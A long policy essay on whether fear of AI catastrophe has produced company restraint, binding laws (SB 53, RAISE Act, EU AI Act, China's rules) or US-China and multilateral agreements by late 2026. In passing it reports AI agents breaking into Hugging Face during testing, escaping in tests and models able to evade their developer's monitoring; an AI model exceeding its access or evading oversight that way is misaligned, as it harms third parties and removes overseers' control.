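Sceptics have two main explanations for the companies' warnings. The simpler one is that the warnings help sell the product by advertising how powerful it is. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, before its share offering, the technology journalist Tae Kim dismissed it as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), according to The Executive Brief.

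Advertising explains the companies' speeches better than their pauses, since it does not require a company to stop its most capable models for 11 days or to let outsiders report that its models can evade its monitoring. But the companies gave up less by these acts than it appears, because caution also brings commercial benefits. Amodei himself says caution attracts staff and sometimes customers. Atlas Daily notes that Anthropic's app went to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused the Pentagon's demands over the use of its models. A company could therefore do most of what Anthropic has done out of enlightened self-interest.

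The other suspicion is that leading companies want rules that their competitors cannot meet. Luo accepts that the incidents were real and the warnings justified, but observes that the companies asking everyone to slow down are the ones in the lead, and insists that genuine warnings must lead to rules that treat everyone alike. Amodei's support for restricting China's access to advanced chips fits this suspicion well, but other parts of his proposal do not. A waiting period for much more capable models would mainly slow the companies that build them first. He also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulation, whereas a company trying to write rules for its own benefit would normally ask for the opposite.

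The record suggests that the fear is sincere enough to produce short delays and substantial spending on security, but not strong enough to make a leading company accept falling behind. Anthropic's engineers and its November delay are the best evidence of sincerity because neither followed an embarrassing incident. But they did not require Anthropic to give up its position.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

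If each company would slow down only with the others, the obvious solution is an agreement among them, but American competition law makes this risky. On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's first essay, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get slower improvements for their money.

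Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* explains, Section 1 cases often depend on whether an agreement existed and which test the court applies. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output are usually illegal in themselves. Judges assess some other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

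The suit may be difficult to win, because companies can lawfully make the same decision separately. When Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, they could have been announcing a deal or expressing an opinion. Amodei has since described Anthropic's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", which could help the company defend itself against the accusation of conspiracy.

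A real pacing agreement would be harder to defend, even if everyone who signed it was sincerely afraid. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The court rejected the defence, holding that competitors may not restrain competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is too dangerous would be making a very similar argument. Courts usually treat joint technical standards more leniently, so the companies could agree on how to test models with less legal risk than on how fast to build them.

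Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their damages. Unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev, the heads of rival AI companies need legal advice before they discuss restraint with each other. But they can lawfully join in asking the government to impose limits on all of them. These rules help explain why staff addressed their July petition to Washington, and why Anthropic says it wants a "lawful" mechanism for pacing. Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law or write the limits into law itself.

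## Has the fear become binding law?

Several governments have passed binding rules for frontier AI since 2023. Most of these rules require companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and a few require tests or audits. None limits how capable a model may be or how quickly companies may improve it.

The table lists the main laws, starting with those that require only disclosure. Some apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, or arithmetic steps.

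| Law | In force | Who it covers | Main duty | Penalty | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | None set in the order | No |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
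| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Civil penalties | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Models on the EU market, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU market |
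| China's generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Services open to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, registration and control of content | Warnings, or suspension of the service | Yes, if it serves the public |

### Disclosure

The first American rules lasted less than fifteen months. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, so loss of control appeared in a presidential order about seven months after the pause letter. Because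 Congress had never passed the order, Donald Trump could revoke it without a vote there, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

California's SB 53 is now the main American disclosure law. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. The frameworks must cover the creation of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50's summary.

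SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, so a voluntary commitment is enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. But each company decides what to promise, and may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Enforcement is another weakness. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to detect violations. The law does protect whistleblowers, which partly answers the objection. But the maximum fine, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company big enough to have the full set of duties.

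### From SB 1047 to SB 53

A year earlier, California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, whose history shows how a fear can lose most of its force as it is written into law. The bill's backers included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, mostly argued for it as a guard against misuse. He told KQED that the question was whether AI would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, which was "not science fiction at all".

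The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Digital Trends explained that before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have forbidden releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and made developers liable in some circumstances. It was unusual in regulating training itself, when a model has no customers and the public may not know it exists.

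Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic cautiously favoured it after Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The opponents included Google, Meta and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) also lists OpenAI among them, although its chief executive had signed the extinction statement the year before.

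California's State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom accepted that AI might cause catastrophic harm but objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He argued that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

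The point about small models is fair, but it supports a second law better than it supports a veto. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, while the risks of particular uses become clear only later. If the aim is to act before a dangerous model exists, computation is one of the few things a regulator can measure in time. Newsom also had an economic reason for caution. His message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

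After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report emphasised transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Wiener to try again. The August 2025 version of SB 53 still required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex, but the final law did not. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

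SB 53 kept the earlier bill's focus on catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators had agreed to replace much of the text with language closer to that of California's SB 53. The version that takes effect in January omits the ban but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 does, according to the summary of duties in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

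### Audits and tests

Illinois brought back the audits that California had removed. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own rules, which answers much of ARI's objection to SB 53. But if those rules are weak, a company can pass the audit and still build something dangerous.

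The EU AI Act goes further. Its strictest duties for developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out.

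These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand access to a model and its source code under *Article 92*, and can "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model under *Article 93*. If the company does not comply, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million.

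Most of the companies concerned have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. Under its Measure 4.2, the nearest thing to a stop rule in any of these laws, a signatory may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first reduce them and assess them again.

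Each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as companies did after the Seoul summit in 2024, but it must now define measurable risk levels, leave a safety margin and send the Commission a detailed justification. It must also give outside evaluators access to many new models, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

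The European Commission has been slow to use its strongest powers. It calls technical dialogue with companies the "first tool of choice". Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

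OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach twelve days before the enforcement powers began. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post. By October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

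The EU did postpone other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. High-risk systems inside regulated products have until August 2028. Lawfare says the postponement does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

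### How catastrophe entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators could hardly leave such models out. A few weeks after the March 2023 pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament responded with an open letter. They distanced themselves from the pause letter's more alarmist claims but shared its main concern, and promised rules for very powerful AI. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the Parliament.

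The Parliament wanted developers of all such models to identify and reduce risks, with help from independent experts. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding duties. They worried about European companies such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which had far less money than their American competitors. The compromise that December kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest ones for models with systemic risk, and left most of the detail to the code of practice.

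Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, then chaired one of the groups that wrote the code's safety chapter. This is close to what Peter Haas meant by an epistemic community carrying its view into government. The code also reflects that community's view. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists loss of control, weapons and self-replicating models alongside discrimination and disinformation. The code's compulsory list covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

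Still, fear of catastrophe explains only a small part of the Act. The code's stated overarching objective is to improve the EU's internal market, promote trustworthy AI and protect health, safety and rights. The largest disaster Recital 110 describes is a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city", a field of activity or a community, which is far short of human extinction.

Consumer protection and civil rights explain the Act's outright bans much better than fear of catastrophe does. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into such images made with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's xAI, and the ban took effect less than eleven months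 later, on 2 December. More than three years of warnings about extinction have not produced a ban of their own. The difference is not very surprising, because the images had identifiable victims and a country loses no strategic advantage by banning them.

### China's power to refuse

China's Interim Measures for generative AI give the government strong powers over AI companies, but fear of catastrophe is not the main reason for them. A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, so in practice officials can keep a chatbot from the public until it satisfies them. They can also suspend a service later.

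The rules are mostly about content. They require AI output to respect "core socialist values" and forbid it to incite subversion. They also cover more familiar concerns such as discrimination, privacy and false information. Political control and consumer protection explain these requirements better than fear of losing control of AI. The rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore build a highly capable model for its own use without falling under them, while a far weaker public chatbot would need approval.

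### Bills in Washington and London

Congress has considered stronger rules, but by early December 2026 it had passed none. Most of the proposals would also override state law, so passing one could remove state limits while adding federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

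In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected to losing state protections. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Restrepo thought it could become the first comprehensive American framework for frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

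A Senate draft reported in September would go further, giving AI companies a duty of care and letting Washington block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If Congress passed the blocking power and officials used it, it would restrain frontier AI more than all three state laws combined, because none of those can stop a release. But a president would appoint those officials, and Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to Uuk. A federal law with weak enforcement and a broad override could leave companies with fewer limits than they have now.

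The administration's June order against Anthropic forced two models offline, showing how much power the government can use without an AI statute. But companies and rivals cannot rely on a rule that applies only when officials decide to act.

In Britain, the Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but no bill has followed. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His foreign secretary had told the Security Council that the executives warning about AI were right, so disbelief does not explain the delay. Britain also has a developer to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A government that expects the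 AI race to continue elsewhere may see little benefit in restricting its own laboratories first.

### No ceiling and no speed limit

A computing threshold determines which rules apply to an AI model but doesn't cap the computing used to train it. In Europe, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations has to do more testing and reporting, but it may then train one with a hundred times as many operations under the same rules. The 1963 test ban, by contrast, prohibited signatories outright from exploding nuclear bombs in the atmosphere.

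The EU rules come closest to a binding limit, since the Commission can take a model off the European market if its risks are too high. But the rules limit risk rather than capability, so an extremely capable model may stay on sale if the company can persuade regulators that its safeguards work. That may well be the better policy if safeguards keep pace with capability, but it offers much less protection if nobody can tell whether they have. Many employees of the leading companies now fear that this is true of their own unreleased models.

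The laws also apply mainly to products, but recursive self-improvement could happen before a company has anything to sell. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this gap, because its exception for purely internal systems does not cover models with systemic risk. Even so, the Act would probably not cover a model that a company used only in California to design its successor. SB 53 does cover such models. It requires large developers to describe in a published framework how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. But it lets each company decide how much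 of that risk is acceptable.

No law in force sets a maximum rate of progress either, or requires a waiting period like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed. The EU code does require a company to settle its safety framework at least two weeks before putting a new model on the market. That could delay a launch, but the company's researchers could keep working on the next model.

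## Has the fear produced agreements between governments?

A government that passes its own AI law has no assurance that rival countries will hold back too. An international agreement could provide some, and governments have met often to discuss AI since the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Their agreements fall on a four-step scale, from lowest to highest: statements of what governments believe or intend, lasting channels for exchanging information, shared standards (rules or tests they agree to use), and binding limits. By early December 2026 governments had agreed on shared standards in a few cases, but not on a binding limit for frontier AI.

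### From Seoul to New Delhi

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to defining a limit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Their examples included a model that gave terrorists real help with chemical or biological weapons, and one that evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Governments could later have turned these thresholds into caps, but the ministers promised only to develop proposals before the next summit. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign.

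The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, adopted no thresholds. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to jobs, energy use and wider access to the technology. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final statement. They praised the earlier summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, but wrote nothing about catastrophe or loss of control.

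The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of whether a government feared catastrophe.

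Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, access for poorer countries and energy efficiency. Safety appeared mainly as a way to build trust in the technology, and the measures were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration did not require it to accept global governance.

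Fading fear only partly explains this change of subject. Most of the countries that joined the later summits have no frontier AI company to restrain, and their more immediate worry is being left without the technology. As more countries took part, the agenda moved towards what most of them wanted.

### The institutes and the scientific report

The most durable results of the early summits are technical bodies. Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, and other countries followed. In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, met in San Francisco to launch an international network of such bodies. China was not a member, and set up its own association of AI safety institutions in early 2025.

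In an early joint exercise, members of the network tested a model made by Meta and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Two governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities if their laboratories measure the same model differently, so common testing methods count as a shared standard, though a partial one. The institutes have mostly relied on companies to give them access, and the network cannot stop a release.

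Governments have renamed their AI safety bodies as the politics has changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Critics read the new names as a retreat, but this is only partly right for Britain. Its institute dropped questions of bias and concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which are closer to catastrophe.

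The International AI Safety Report has also survived, and about thirty countries have nominated advisers for it. But the United States, which supported the first full edition in January 2025, did not support the second a year later. The report is still a channel between governments, but it is less useful for creating shared fear if the country with the most powerful AI companies will not endorse it.

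### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides announced no further meeting. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment both governments published.

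The two leaders gave up very little by agreeing not to let a machine start a nuclear war, since neither had an obvious reason to allow it, and the agreement included no way to check compliance. Even so, it is a rare example of the two publicly ruling out the same path to disaster, and it gave each some evidence of what the other feared.

The agreement of September 2026 began as an American proposal. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments had agreed to a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue.

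Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September discussions as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations. This arrangement let the two governments discuss AI safety in meetings they were already holding. It also assigned the subject to officials who mainly handled tariffs, and meant that a breakdown in the trade talks could also disrupt the AI dialogue.

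*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical accounts from the White House and the Chinese State Council. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

The American and Chinese accounts also use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout the passage on the dialogue. SI is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so an American promise to discuss SI is not a promise to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

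*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. If they went on to use the same tests, they would have a shared standard between the two countries where it would matter most.

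### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, with trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for SI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control SI and would not allow them.

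The next day, Bessent gave a more specific account, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and the launching of a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target and destroyed one vehicle would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but probably not a rule that covered only major operations.

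Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It does not mention a military agreement or minimum guardrails, but official summaries leave things out, so the agreement may well exist. The Chinese account therefore does not settle which version is right. Nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

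The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It would also be a change of position for the United States and China, which both declined in February 2026 to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 countries endorsed at a conference in Spain. For now, the Lima statement is better evidence of shared fear because both governments published it in the same terms.

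It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the two presidents did talk about AI there. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session of experts or officials, or any agreement on testing. The public result of the November exchange is therefore limited to undefined guardrails and an American account of a military understanding.

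The rivalry continued around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that this had nothing to do with the military understanding. He may be right, since two countries can race to build a technology and still agree not to let it start a war. If so, the understanding would not slow the race.

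### The channel and the hotline

Several commentators compared the AI channel to the 1963 hotline. Both are meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Before the Washington summit, 高 reported in the newspaper Sing Tao Daily that the emergency line was meant to cover dangers such as AI agents that had escaped control.

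The hotline was defined in far more detail. The two governments signed a memorandum with an annex that specified the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the equipment at each end. The line was working ten weeks later. Nearly eight weeks after the AI announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had already pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count.

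The two arrangements also differ in legal weight. The 1963 memorandum was a signed agreement that took effect immediately, although it set no penalty for failing to use the line. The AI channel rests on parallel announcements by two governments, and either could abandon it without breaking a treaty. According to Wu, Washington and Beijing agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, so they are willing to make firmer commitments on some security matters.

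A bigger difference is that a government might not know about an AI incident when it needed to send a message. Kennedy and Khrushchev each commanded the forces whose movements might alarm the other. An AI incident is likely to begin inside a company, which may be slow to notice it, as OpenAI was with its agents' breach in Australia. If the next victim were in China, the American government could not warn Beijing until the company had noticed the breach and told Washington, however fast the line between the two capitals.

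### Wider agreements

The United Nations has created two bodies that include almost every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments and others. The panel assesses evidence once a year but may not prescribe policy, and both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

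These bodies are channels for communication, and they may matter most to countries with no safety institute, which can now get advice from scientists who do not work for an American or Chinese company. But the panel has no power to inspect laboratories, and the exclusion of military AI leaves out the uses that rival governments have most reason to fear.

The only treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, but China was not. The convention binds a signatory only once that signatory has ratified it and it has entered into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council members.

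Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for risk assessments and for remedies when AI violates someone's rights. For the rest of the private sector, each party must address the risks but can choose its own measures instead of applying the convention's duties directly.

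The convention's exemptions cover much of what would matter in an arms race. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test like the ones in which OpenAI's agents escaped, but not a laboratory that trained a far more capable model without such interference.

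The convention also requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but does not require it to impose one. Governments report to a conference of the parties. The convention is a shared standard with legal force, but it does not meet the definition of a binding limit because it sets no common prohibition or cap and no penalty for breach.

### Manchester and Miami

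On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

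Human control will be the easiest to agree on, because Xi endorses it in his own speeches and Bessent says that Trump accepted a form of it. Disclosure and independent checks would require governments to reveal information or make their companies reveal it. If the G20 agreed on common rules for either, the compact would be a shared standard, but probably not a binding one, since G20 leaders normally issue declarations rather than treaties.

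Burnham also needs American support, and the United States has been using its G20 presidency this year to argue against new institutions. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reported on 1 September that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The next day, the group's technology ministers issued a consensus statement that covered AI alongside research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026).

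The G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*), so there was no result as of early December. Local experts expected AI to be a major topic, and Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year there.

The table places each outcome on the scale.

| Outcome | Step reached | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Statement | No common tests or limits |
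| Seoul, 2024 | Statement | Ministers promised thresholds but did not set them |
| Paris, 2025, and New Delhi, 2026 | Statement | General aims and voluntary measures |
| US-China statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Statement | No means of checking |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, 2026 | Statement, known from the American side | No published terms |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Channel, promised | No public rules for its use |
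| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Channel | Advice and discussion only |
| International AI Safety Report | Channel | Evidence without recommendations that bind |
| Network of safety institutes | Shared standard, in part | Common methods, but no power over companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared standard, binding on parties once in force | No common cap, and broad exemptions |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | A proposal for 2027 |

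### Did nuclear limits start this way?

On a hopeful reading, these are early steps, and nuclear agreements also began with talk. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline six weeks before they signed the test ban. Five years earlier, in 1958, experts from East and West meeting in Geneva had agreed on a design for a network of posts to detect nuclear tests. The governments never built the network, but the design gave negotiators a specific proposal to argue about. The safety institutes could do the same for AI by agreeing on how to measure a model's danger before governments agree to any limits.

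Thomas Greminger heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) says he thinks no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a shared perception of threat "may be sufficient" to get even rivals to negotiate. He concedes that international efforts have been "mostly disjointed and reactive", because powerful countries and companies want to exploit AI for themselves. He supports a light global compact that would define extreme risks, set minimum safeguards and prepare a collective response. His precedents include the protection of the ozone layer and nuclear non-proliferation.

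Events in 2026 partly support the idea that fear can get rival governments talking. Within about two months of the Hugging Face breach, an American government that had rejected global governance of AI proposed an incident channel to its main rival. But getting rivals to talk is much easier than getting them to give something up. On the same day as the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Even after eighty years of nuclear weapons, their shared fear produced no limits at that summit. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

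On a less hopeful reading, the summits have moved away from restraint. Governments acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and promised thresholds for it at Seoul, then turned to opportunity and access at Paris and New Delhi. The governments that met in Seoul did not deliver the thresholds on time, and the United States later opposed the UN panel and new bodies at the G20. On this reading, the meetings may even do some harm, because a leader who has signed a declaration can claim to have acted.

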